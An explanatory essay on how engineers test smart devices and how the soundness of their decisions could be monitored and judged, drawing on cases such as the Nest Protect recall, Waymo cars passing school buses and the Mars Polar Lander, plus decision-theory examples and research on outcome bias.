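# Monitoring whether smart objects decide soundly over their lifetime

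## Smart objects, functional tests and the proposal to monitor decisions

A smart object is a physical device that senses, computes, decides and acts, usually while connected to a network. Examples include smoke alarms that owners control from a phone, implanted defibrillators and self-driving cars. Engineers have well-established ways of testing whether the parts of such a device function. Checking whether the device decides well over years of use takes different methods, because a person or mechanism has to examine its decisions and their consequences.

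The Nest Protect, a household smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, shows this gap. Nest Labs, a Californian company, began selling it in November 2013, with a feature that let owners hush some alerts by waving an arm near it. Six months later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 440,000 units. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near the alarm during a fire could keep it from sounding immediately. Engadget's *Nest stops selling Protect smoke alarms, says they can be accidentally silenced* (2014) reported the company's explanation that the software could misread ordinary movements near the unit as a wave. Nest had received no reports of injury or damage, and it repaired the alarms with a software update that switched the wave feature off.

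The alarm also tests itself. Google's *How Nest Protect lets you know it's working*, a help page for owners, lists what the self-test checks every 200 seconds: power, the smoke sensor, the carbon monoxide sensor and Wi-Fi. When the lights go out at night, the unit glows green if its sensors work and it has enough power. None of those checks exercises the software that has to tell a wave from a person hurrying past, so a recalled unit would presumably have passed and glowed green. (That is an inference from the list; neither the company nor the regulator reported it.)

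### From sensing to action

The term "smart object" has a wide and a narrow sense. *Smart Objects as Building Blocks for the Internet of Things* (Kortuem, Kawsar and colleagues, 2010) applies it to physical objects that have sensing, processing and network capabilities, interpret events around them and act autonomously. Internet engineers have also used it for devices with limited energy, memory or bandwidth. *Smart Object Architectural Considerations* (Tschofenig, 2015) calls this narrower definition fuzzy because device capabilities form a continuum. The wide sense is more useful for questions about decisions, because devices with ample power and memory, such as cars, can also make bad decisions.

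One of Kortuem and colleagues' prototypes was a chemical drum with storage rules in its software. When workers place several of these drums side by side, sensors register temperature, vibration and how close the other drums are. The drums then access one another's rules, and the reasoning passes from drum to drum until the group reaches an inference, for instance that their combined volume exceeds a dangerous limit. The choice is whether to warn, and the action is a notice on the display of every drum that took part.

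The smoke alarm's hush function follows the same steps. A sensor detects motion, the software infers that someone is waving and decides to hush the alarm, and the horn stays quiet. The sensor and horn can both work perfectly even when the inference is wrong.

### How engineers test the parts

Testing begins in the factory because every chip-making process produces some faulty chips. A functional test can find them by applying inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. Trying every input pattern can take too long, because a circuit with n input lines and no memory has 2ⁿ possible patterns. NPTEL's *Introduction to Digital Testing*, an Indian online engineering course, gives the example of a circuit with 25 inputs, which has about 33.5 million patterns. At a million patterns a second, testing takes about 33 seconds per chip, or about a year for a million chips. Lecture slides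 from NTHU, a university in Taiwan, give a figure of 3.57 years for a single 50-input circuit, even at ten million tests a second.

Real components are larger still. *Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 book chapter by the Portuguese electronics engineers Semião, Santos and colleagues, gives the example of a module that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. Its 128 input lines allow 2¹²⁸ patterns, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion patterns a second would take around 10²² years.

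Manufacturers therefore run a structural test, which checks the individual gates and wires instead of the circuit's overall function. The 25-input circuit in the NPTEL course outputs 1 only when every input is 1. Engineers can build it from five five-input gates whose outputs feed a sixth. Testing each gate on every combination of its inputs takes 6 × 32 = 192 patterns, compared with 33.5 million for testing the whole circuit that way.

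A fault model reduces the work further. The usual model assumes that a defect leaves a wire permanently stuck at 0 or 1. When the first input is set to 0 and the other 24 to 1, a healthy circuit outputs 0. If the first input wire or the output of its gate is stuck at 1, the circuit outputs 1, so a single pattern covers both defects. The NPTEL course lists "Functionality is not tested" as a drawback, but adds that this has not impaired the sorting of good chips from bad in practice.

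So the standard factory test of a multiplier establishes that the copy being tested matches the design, not that it multiplies correctly on every input. For that, the manufacturer relies on having verified the design beforehand. This works well for hardware because the design does not change afterward.

In a structural test, the tester must be able to set points inside the chip to chosen values (controllability) and read them afterwards (observability). Design for Testability means planning for this when designing the chip. A common technique adds a test mode that links the chip's one-bit storage cells into a single chain, so that the tester can shift in any pattern, run the circuit for one step and shift out the result. Designers may also make it possible to split a complex module into simpler ones during testing.

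Built-in self-test puts the test equipment on the chip itself, so the device can repeat the test in the field as its electronics age, even years after sale. Semião and colleagues distinguish soft degradation, where performance drops, from a hard failure, where a physical defect stops correct operation. Many systems have idle periods in which a self-test can determine whether the device may keep operating, needs maintenance or must shut down. Ageing sensors built into the hardware can track its condition between tests.

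Designers of safety-critical equipment also use redundancy. In triple modular redundancy, they install three copies of a module, feed all three the same input and pass on the majority output, so a fault in one copy does no harm. Voting does not correct a design flaw, however, because all three copies share it. For example, three copies of the same wave-recognition software would all misread the same gesture.

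### Design for Accountability

Semião and colleagues come from this testing tradition, and they start from the premise that a conventional test needs input data, a known function and the correct response to compare against. Ordinary software meets this requirement because a programmer wrote down the rules. Machine-learning software derives its rules from data, and if it keeps learning after sale, the rules keep changing. The tester has no complete specification and often no correct answer to compare the output with. If the model is frozen after sale, the device does not change between tests, but the tester still lacks a complete specification.

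The designer still knows the goal, so Semião and colleagues define the quality of a decision as its ability to achieve goals set in advance. This definition leaves it unclear how to judge a sensible choice that turns out badly. They then ask designers to provide for monitoring of three things during the product's lifetime: the correct operation of the functional parts, the soundness of the decisions, and the consequences of the actions those decisions trigger. They call this Design for Accountability. It closely parallels Design for Testability, in which chip designers add access points for a tester. Designers of smart objects would similarly add whatever an auditor needs to judge a decision.

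How would the judging work? The chapter suggests two simple metrics, a range of values that counts as acceptable in terms of the goal and a maximum number of iterations in which the learning algorithm should reach it. It also calls for merit functions, which combine the relevant variables with weighting factors. There is no formula in the chapter, but the simplest version is a weighted sum:

M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

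Here each x is a measurable feature of the outcome and each w is its weight. For example, a thermostat might choose between two heating plans for the next hour. Plan A gives 55 comfortable minutes and uses 3 kWh, while plan B gives 40 minutes and uses 1 kWh. If each comfortable minute adds 1 point and each kilowatt-hour subtracts 5, plan A scores 40 and plan B scores 35. If each kilowatt-hour subtracts 10, plan A scores 25 and plan B scores 30. The better decision changes with the weights, even though the thermostat and the house stay the same.

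Much of the judgement therefore lies in the weights. Semião and colleagues would allow the variables and weights to change as the product learns over its life, but they don't specify who would approve the changes. This is a weakness, because if the device's own learning could adjust the variables and weights, the device would partly set the standard for its own performance.

When a decision is evaluated depends on the time available. If a device has no authority to act alone, an outside auditor approves or blocks each proposed decision before the device acts. A car in city traffic cannot wait for approval, so evaluation has to come after the act, and as soon as possible in safety-critical systems. Some consequences take years to appear. The chapter compares these cases to medical treatment, where evaluation needs many patients and a long time, and recommends a periodic audit, preferably by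 an independent outsider. Because evaluation after a catastrophic act comes too late to prevent harm, each object should also have a list of actions it may never choose on its own.

An auditor cannot examine software that has changed without notice. The chapter therefore requires smart objects to report the changes that learning and decision-making make to their software and databases. Semião and colleagues concede that this may be hard to implement. The reports may also be hard to use, because for a large neural network a report could be a very long list of changed numbers, with no obvious way to tell how the device will now behave differently.

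The chapter also takes one idea from hardware and one from law. The first adapts triple redundancy by running several objects in parallel on the same input, each with different metrics or weights, and comparing their decisions over a trial period to find the best solution. In ordinary triple redundancy the modules are identical, so a differing output points to a fault. Objects built to differ will routinely disagree even when none is faulty, so the comparison still needs a criterion for "best". The second idea is an embedded "conscience", probably a separate supervising object, that checks decisions against ethical rules. These rules must be impossible to erase but open to updating, and the chapter does not explain how a design could ensure both.

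Semião and colleagues give two examples of accountability, one much harder than the other. The easier one is antivirus software, in which one module monitors whether other code may legitimately access and modify information, applying a criterion to each event as it occurs. The harder one is an AI-based system exploring space, such as a probe, that has to choose which incoming data to keep. The designer supplies a first guess at the plausible range, and the system treats values outside it as outliers. If a huge amount of data then falls outside the range, it could be noise from a failing instrument or the discovery that justified the mission. The paper raises this question without answering it, and no test of the probe's components would settle it.

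The chapter is a proposal, with no implementation or experiment, and it states that sound solutions will need significant research effort. It also raises the question of how to measure the rates of false positives and false negatives, but offers no method. The rates matter because too many false positives halt a system needlessly, while too many false negatives let it drift into unsafe behaviour.

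### Specifications and runtime monitors

Part of the chapter's proposal is known in computer science as runtime monitoring. A runtime monitor is software or hardware that checks a device's behaviour while it is in use. It usually needs a specification, an explicit statement of what the device must or must not do. One line of a smoke alarm's specification might require the horn to sound within ten seconds after smoke passes the alarm level. A monitor with access to the smoke reading and the state of the horn could check this continuously without any information about how the wave software works. It would register a hushed horn in a smoke-filled room as a violation. A self-test, by contrast, checks the parts but not what the device did with a real input.

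Bishop and Cyra (2010) found in *Overcoming Non-Determinism in Testing Smart Devices* that getting the specification right takes work even for a simple device, in their case a commercial alarm unit. They had only the instrument and its user manual, so they turned the manual into a software model of correct behaviour and compared the unit's outputs with it on the bench. Because the manual was imprecise, the model had to permit any behaviour that did not contradict the manual. Close to the alarm limit, small measurement errors also meant that "on" and "off" could both be correct, so the checker had to follow every possible interpretation of the input and discard those that the outputs ruled out.

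Bishop and Cyra ran 4,600 simulated plant events over eight days. The checker flagged 25 discrepancies on the assumption that the unit's reading of a constant input never varied, but only 10 when the model allowed for at least two fresh internal readings a second. All the discrepancies lay near the alarm limits, and separate evidence indicated that the unit's alarm logic was correct, so Bishop and Cyra concluded that the remaining 10 probably came from gaps in their model.

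## How a working device can decide badly

Gaps like those in Bishop and Cyra's model can also hide an error. If a specification leaves out a situation, a device can pass every test based on that specification and still decide badly when the situation arises. The case for monitoring decisions depends on this possibility, and it takes the form of a short argument:

1. A functional test compares a device's outputs with expected outputs.
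2. Expected outputs exist only for situations that someone has specified.
3. In use, devices meet situations that nobody specified.
4. So passing the test does not show that the device's decisions in use are sound.

### Testing the premises

Functional tests ordinarily compare a device's outputs with expected outputs. *From Validation of Medical Devices towards Validation of Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tavčar, Duhovnik and Horváth, 2020) describes how manufacturers validate medical devices. A team draws up a plan from the product specification and a risk assessment, gives the device specific inputs and checks that each response falls within the planned limits. Other tests have looser expectations, as with Bishop and Cyra's checker. A tester who feeds random inputs to a program, for example, may check only that it keeps running. These tests also compare outputs with expected outputs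 if a range or a general property counts as an expected output, but passing a test with a loose expectation reveals little about decisions.

Expected outputs exist only where someone has listed the case or laid down a rule that covers it. Nobody has listed all the products of a 64-bit multiplier, but arithmetic gives the right answer to each. Traffic law also covers unlisted cases. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), all 50 US states require vehicles to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. That rule covers bus stops that lawmakers never considered. This premise is weaker than the claim that expected outputs exist only for specified situations, but it is enough for the argument, because few devices have a rule for everything they may meet. For example, no rule like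 those of arithmetic exists for working out from a phone's motion sensors whether its owner has just crashed a car.

Apple's crash detection feature, introduced in 2022, can misjudge an ordinary activity such as skiing even when no part of the phone is broken. The iPhone 14 calls 911 when it detects a jolt that it classes as similar to a severe car crash, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). MacRumors' *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023) says the owner first gets a ten-second alert, then a ten-second countdown. Skiers often missed both. The dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls in one weekend, and iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reported that none was a real emergency. Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting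 Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) gave one explanation, that to the phone a chairlift ride and a run downhill resemble driving, and the sudden stop at the bottom resembles a crash.

Roller coasters set off the same feature. Jess Kropczynski, an information technology professor, said the feature was "doing its job" by announcing what it was set to find, though the result could often be a false positive (University of Cincinnati, *WCPO*, 2022, a summary of a local television report).

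Emergency services disagreed about whether the calls were worth having. Summit County's interim director told KUNC that the calls diverted essential resources from people who needed them. A dispatch supervisor in a different Summit County, in Utah, wanted skiers to leave the feature on, pointing out in AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 crash detection still sending deluge of false alarms from skiers* that somebody could hit a tree and lie unconscious out of sight. So even when a device's makers have handled a situation poorly, people can disagree about whether the device decided badly.

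Tavčar and colleagues give general reasons to expect such situations. A failed component or a change in the surroundings creates a situation nobody has validated, and adaptive systems alter their own features in ways their designers did not fully foresee.

A manufacturer can keep a device out of situations it handles badly. A recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, concerned software in Waymo's self-driving taxis that could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. While Waymo worked on a remedy in 2026, it tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate. Such limits help only once someone has recognised that the device handles a situation badly. Another notice from NHTSA (2026), in June, covered 3,871 Waymo driving systems that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed.

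The argument's conclusion is modest, and testing can still provide evidence about decisions. Suppose a tester draws n independent situations from real use and the device decides well in all of them. If p is the true rate of bad decisions, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so a rate much above 3/n is unlikely. For example, if a car decides well in 3,000 such encounters with school buses, the tester can be fairly confident that it gets fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong.

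One error in 1,000 may still be too many. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that the company's cars handled thousands of school bus encounters every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). At 3,000 encounters a week, that rate would mean three illegal passes a week. The calculation also assumes that the software and the streets stay the same, and that somebody can tell which encounters went wrong.

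Passing a test shows even less if the requirement is wrong. According to *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008), the goal of DO-178B, then the guideline for aircraft software, was to establish that software exactly matched its requirements, rather than that it was safe. Rushby thought the process was very effective at this, and he expected most software failures to come from violated assumptions instead.

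### Sorting cases by parts and by decisions

Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented case of a device deciding badly while its parts worked. Its cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

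This explanation comes from the report Waymo submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo stated that the sensors "remained fully functional" during these passes and that no collision occurred. Its field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the behaviour.

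By late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the update, according to Blad. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the passes. On 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

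Later in 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had come after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The same visible error can evidently have more than one cause, so fixing one does not show that the decisions are now sound.

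A device with faulty parts can also make sound decisions. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 that was flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 when two of its engines lost power for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever was healthier. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send data to the rest of the aircraft. It worked out the correct commands for the pumps, but the pumps never received them, so leaving that computer in charge was the wrong decision. The backup did not take over because the two computers had not both reported failure. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

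In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, had both faulty parts and a bad response to them. The unit that measured the aircraft's motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made what Rushby calls "wild excursions". Similarly, in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a sensor sent a false reading to flight-control software, which ran as written and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

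An undisputed case of working parts and a sound decision is harder to find, because investigators rarely write reports about those. One candidate is a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off hours, and a Waymo car struck her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If those figures are right, the decision to brake was sound. They don't show whether the earlier decision to travel at 17 mph past double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard was sound, and Blad reported that NHTSA was looking into how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

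| | Sound decision | Unsound decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts working** | Waymo car brakes for a child in Santa Monica, 2026 (on Waymo's account; regulator investigating) | Waymo cars drive on past stopped school buses, 2025 |
| **Parts faulty** | Airbus A340 computer works out the right pump commands but cannot send them, 2005 | Boeing 777 autopilot responds to essentially random data, 2005 |

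A self-test can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. Each entry is a single decision, because one incident can involve several decisions of different quality.

### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Making each component more reliable does not prevent such accidents. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999.

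*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, gives a probable cause reconstructed from tests, because the lander sent no data during its descent. Each leg carried a sensor to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, with the lander still on its parachute, the sensors tended to give a brief false signal. The software accepted a signal as real if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and most of the false ones did. At 40 metres above the ground, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the stored false one and shut down the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the surface at about 22, compared with a planned 2.4.

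In Leveson's view, nothing failed, because the sensors produced noise that engineers expected and the software did what its requirements said. The review board judged that the software "was not properly implemented", because its designers had meant it to ignore early signals. The two disagree over whether to judge the software by its written requirements or by its designers' intent. An excerpt from the review in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's shows that a requirement to ignore the false signals existed but was not specific enough. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements specification nor the test plans called for a check of immunity to such signals. The code therefore nearly met its written specification but defeated the specification's purpose.

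A test could have exposed the problem. Graham Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during testing, and that engineers did not repeat the tests with the wiring corrected. The software was arguably faulty, which makes the lander a doubtful example of a device whose parts worked, so the table omits it.

### Where engineering standards draw the line

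The car industry has separate standards for the two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops responding. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions. These can result from an incomplete specification or from inadequate performance, such as when a camera cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

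ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers are supposed to make known hazardous scenarios safer through design, look for unknown ones through testing, and keep monitoring after release. In effect, the standard is based on the assumption that devices will meet situations nobody specified.

Which of the two standards applies depends on what the designers intended. If Waymo's engineers had specified that a car must always stay put for a school bus, and a coding error made it move, that would be a malfunction. If they had never settled whether staying put mattered more than getting out of the way, the specification was insufficient. Waymo's remedy suggests the second explanation, since the updated software no longer gives priority to getting out of the way. Its recall report does not classify the problem under either standard.

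Software engineers draw a related distinction between a product's own properties and the results people get from it. Šenk and Crowley, researchers at the French institute Inria, summarise the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which listed reliability, security and functional suitability among the characteristics of product quality, and effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage as those of quality in use. The current edition, from 2023, covers only product quality, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 25019, covers quality in use. Neither category quite covers the soundness of a decision. Quality in use depends on results, so a reckless decision that happened to turn out well could score highly.

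Šenk and Crowley's model groups the qualities of smart objects into four dimensions: innate, cognitive, social and suitability. Reliability and durability are innate qualities. Cognitive qualities enable an object to behave appropriately by perceiving, learning, understanding and reasoning about its environment, and then taking relevant action. The model therefore treats decision-making separately from whether the parts work. But Šenk and Crowley were still developing objective tests for these qualities, and they expected that some would need evaluation under real-world conditions.

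### Is a bad decision just a gap in the specification?

A sceptic could accept all these cases and still argue that an unsound decision is just a functional failure against a fuller specification, not a separate kind of failure. If the lander's requirements had described the false signal, its software would have failed an ordinary test. The rule about school buses was already in state law, so a car that drives past one is not working correctly, even if its sensors are. On this view, engineers should write better specifications and test against them.

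Much of this is right. "Working" always means working according to some standard, and changing the standard can move a case to another column or row of the table. The objection largely succeeds for the Mars Polar Lander, where engineers knew about the false signal before launch and could have specified exactly how the software should handle it. The objection is also useful in practice, because once engineers recognise a dangerous action, they can often turn it into a rule that a runtime monitor checks.

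But a device with a complete rule can still misjudge whether the rule applies. On 12 January the Waymo car received a wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, in an earlier case in Atlanta, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible. Engineers could add a rule that a car must wait whenever its view of a stopped school bus is blocked, but they would then have to decide how long it should wait, how certain the signal reading must be before it moves, and how much weight to give a remote assistant's answer over its own cameras. Traffic law does not settle those questions. The phone on the ski slope has the same difficulty. "Call for help after a serious crash" is a good rule, but the phone has only a pattern of motion from which to detect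 a crash.

Learned behaviour is also hard to test against a specification. Engineers train software to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. They can specify results, such as not hitting anyone, but many different decisions are compatible with that, and some are much better than others. An ideal specification may exist in principle, but engineers cannot test a device against it unless someone has written it down.

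Writing ever longer specifications is also expensive. Tavčar and colleagues cite a US Air Force programme in which design-time testing already took 27% of the cost of developing a system. The programme warned that, without new technologies, verification and validation could reach 67% for new flight control systems.

Finally, somebody has to discover what the fuller specification should contain. Waymo's engineers reordered the priorities around school buses after field monitoring showed cars driving on when they should have waited. They had to recognise those decisions as bad before they could write the improved rule.

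## What makes a decision sound

Waymo's engineers could recognise driving past a stopped school bus as a bad decision because state law forbids it. Laws cover few decisions, so a reviewer needs another standard for the rest. A decision might count as sound if it achieved the device's goal, had the best expected result given the information available, stayed within set limits, or came from a proper process.

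A household water valve shows how these standards differ. The valve shuts off the supply pipe when its software detects a possible leak. Suppose that a missed leak causes 2,000 euros of damage, that a needless closure costs the household 40 euros in inconvenience, and that closing always prevents the damage. One evening the water flow is unusual, the software puts the probability of a leak at 10%, and the valve closes. The owner finds that there was no leak and that a guest had left a tap running.

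### Four standards for one closure

The standard Semião and colleagues propose is the ability to achieve goals set in advance, which for the valve means preventing damage without cutting off the water needlessly. This time it cut off the water needlessly, so the decision was a failure by its result. Judging by results, however, would favour a valve that costs the household more. About 90 in 100 alarms like this one are false, so a valve that never closes gets the right result 90 times and one that always closes gets it 10 times. Over those 100 alarms, never closing costs the household about 20,000 euros, while always closing costs 3,600.

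The word "ability" allows a better reading, in which a good decision is one that tends to achieve the goal, whether or not it does so on a given evening. Expected cost makes this precise:

Expected cost of an action = Σ P(s) × C(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability on the information available at the time, C(s) is what the action costs in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The valve has only two states to consider, a leak and no leak:

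- Staying open: 0.10 × 2,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 200 euros
- Closing: 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 40 = 36 euros

Closing was therefore sound, and the forgotten tap does not change that. The two actions have the same expected cost when p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 40, which gives a break-even probability of 40/2,040, or about 2%. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards for the underlying principle that a decision is a bet, and its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

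Limits, by contrast, rule out some decisions but do not rank the rest. Suppose the same pipe feeds fire sprinklers, and the designers forbid the valve to close while the sprinklers are running. Closing the valve that evening broke no limit. Leaving it open would have broken none either, although it would have cost 164 euros more on average.

A proper process includes gathering evidence that is cheap to get. Suppose the valve can also read a moisture sensor on the floor, which detects 95% of leaks and gives a false signal in 10% of cases without one. If the valve closes only when the floor is wet, missed leaks cost an average of 0.10 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 10 euros and needless closures cost 0.90 × 0.10 × 40 = 3.60. The total is 13.60 euros, compared with 36 for closing without a reading. The reading is therefore worth up to 22.40 euros, ignoring any damage a leak does during the check, and it costs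 almost nothing. A valve that closed without reading the sensor made the best choice on the information it had, but it should have read the sensor first.

More evidence is not always worth having, though. If the moisture sensor detected only 80% of leaks and gave a false signal in 20% of cases without a leak, a dry reading would lower the probability of a leak from 10% to 2.7%. That is still above break-even, so the valve should close whatever the reading, and taking one would not improve the decision.

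People tend to reward pointless checks. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of cancer who had agreed with her physician to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray that was positive for 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it could raise her probability to only about 17%, so there was no reason to order one. On a scale from −30 to 30, 41 students gave physicians who ordered the X-ray an average of 11.2 when the woman had cancer and 16.8 when she did not. Physicians who rightly skipped it averaged −9.3 when she had cancer and −1.0 when she did not. Reviewers with the same habit would mark down a device for skipping a useless check.

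These standards can be combined by calling a decision sound if it was a reasonable choice given the device's goals and the information it had, or should have had, at the time. The goals determine how bad each outcome is and what limits apply. Including information the device should have had means that how it gathers information also matters. Reaching the goal once is at most evidence that the decision was sound.

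Asking experts whether a decision was reasonable may not be a reliable substitute for doing the arithmetic. In *Appropriateness of Care*, a RAND study, eight physicians judged when endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery, was appropriate. They also estimated the chances of outcomes such as a stroke, with and without the operation, for 45 kinds of case. The researchers used these estimates to calculate when the operation was appropriate, and the results agreed significantly with the physicians' overall judgements for only two of the eight. The comparison does not show whether the judgements or the estimates were at fault.

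### One decision and the policy behind it

Suppose the valve's maker checks every alarm that the software gave a 10% probability of being a leak, and finds that only 1% were leaks. At 1%, staying open costs 20 euros on average and closing costs 39.60, so the valves should have stayed open. Each closure still followed correctly from the software's estimate. The fault is in the policy, the whole procedure the device uses to turn sensor readings into estimates and estimates into actions.

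The software in this case is badly calibrated. A device is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, an engineer groups past decisions by the probability the device gave and counts how often the event occurred in each group.

The number of cases needed depends on the question. If the 10% estimate were right, the chance of 30 false alarms in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so such a run is good reason to doubt the estimate. Showing that the true rate is below the 2% break-even takes about 150 alarms if none is a leak, and more if one or two are. A household with five alarms a year would take 30 years to collect 150, while a maker with 10,000 valves would take about a day. However, pooling the alarms assumes that the homes are similar, and someone still has to find out which alarms were leaks.

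Poorly calibrated software can still make the right decision. If 5% of the alarms were leaks instead of 10%, closing the valve would still be right, because it would cost an average of 38 euros per alarm, compared with 100 for leaving it open. Good calibration is also not enough to ensure good decisions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 alarms are leaks, and the software gives every alarm a 1% probability of being a leak. It is perfectly calibrated, but the valves never close, and the leaks cost 20,000 euros. If better software could narrow the leaks down to 50 alarms, closing the valves only for those would cause 40 needless closures and cost 1,600 euros in total.

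An unsound policy eventually makes individual decisions unsound too. The first few closures based on the mistaken 10% estimate were reasonable. Once the maker has records of hundreds of false alarms, the valves should have the correct figure, and closing on the old estimate is no longer reasonable.

The phones that called for help from Colorado ski slopes can be judged in the same way. None of 71 calls was for a real emergency, so if the calls were independent, the share of real crashes among such calls was probably below about 4%. Calling may still have been sound, because even at exactly 4%, it is right if missing a real crash is more than 24 times as bad as a needless call. The dispatchers who disagreed about the feature may have differed only in how bad they considered each error.

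### Reviewers who know how it turned out

Anyone who reviews the valve's decision the next day will probably know about the forgotten tap. Baron and Hershey tested whether knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement of a decision, an effect they called outcome bias. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings were on average 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

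Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

A physician might know something the description leaves out, so another experiment used money gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated a decision to gamble about 10 points higher on the 60-point scale when the gamble won. They also rated a decision to decline a gamble 5 points higher when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

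In the last experiment, a student drew a card from a "mystery" deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Red cards won 20 dollars and black cards won nothing. Drawing red was a reason to stay with the mystery deck and drawing black was a reason to switch, so a student who lost and switched chose better than one who won and switched. But of the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

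These were small samples, but larger ones have since confirmed the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. This is a large gap, at 1.1 standard deviations, but it comes from a single scenario. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, found averages of 1.66 and 0.88 for the same case, and similar ones when it repeated the question. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the bias in all four dilemmas it tested, but to different degrees, so reviewers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

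Expertise does not remove the bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, had 112 anaesthesiologists review 21 cases in which a patient came to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was changed to temporary. The bias also persists when a machine decides. In an experiment by Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), reported in *Ain't blaming you*, participants rewarded or penalised an agent for a risky investment. The result strongly influenced their judgement, both when the agent chose the investment and when the agent left the choice to an algorithm.

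Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who know an event happened overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. Suppose a valve stays open on good evidence that the probability of a leak is 1%, and the kitchen floods. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the evidence must have pointed to a leak, while one with outcome bias accepts the 1% and still calls the decision bad. Storing the device's inputs and estimates helps against hindsight bias because the reviewer can check the original evidence. It helps less against outcome bias, which appeared in Baron and Hershey's experiments even though the students had the exact probabilities.

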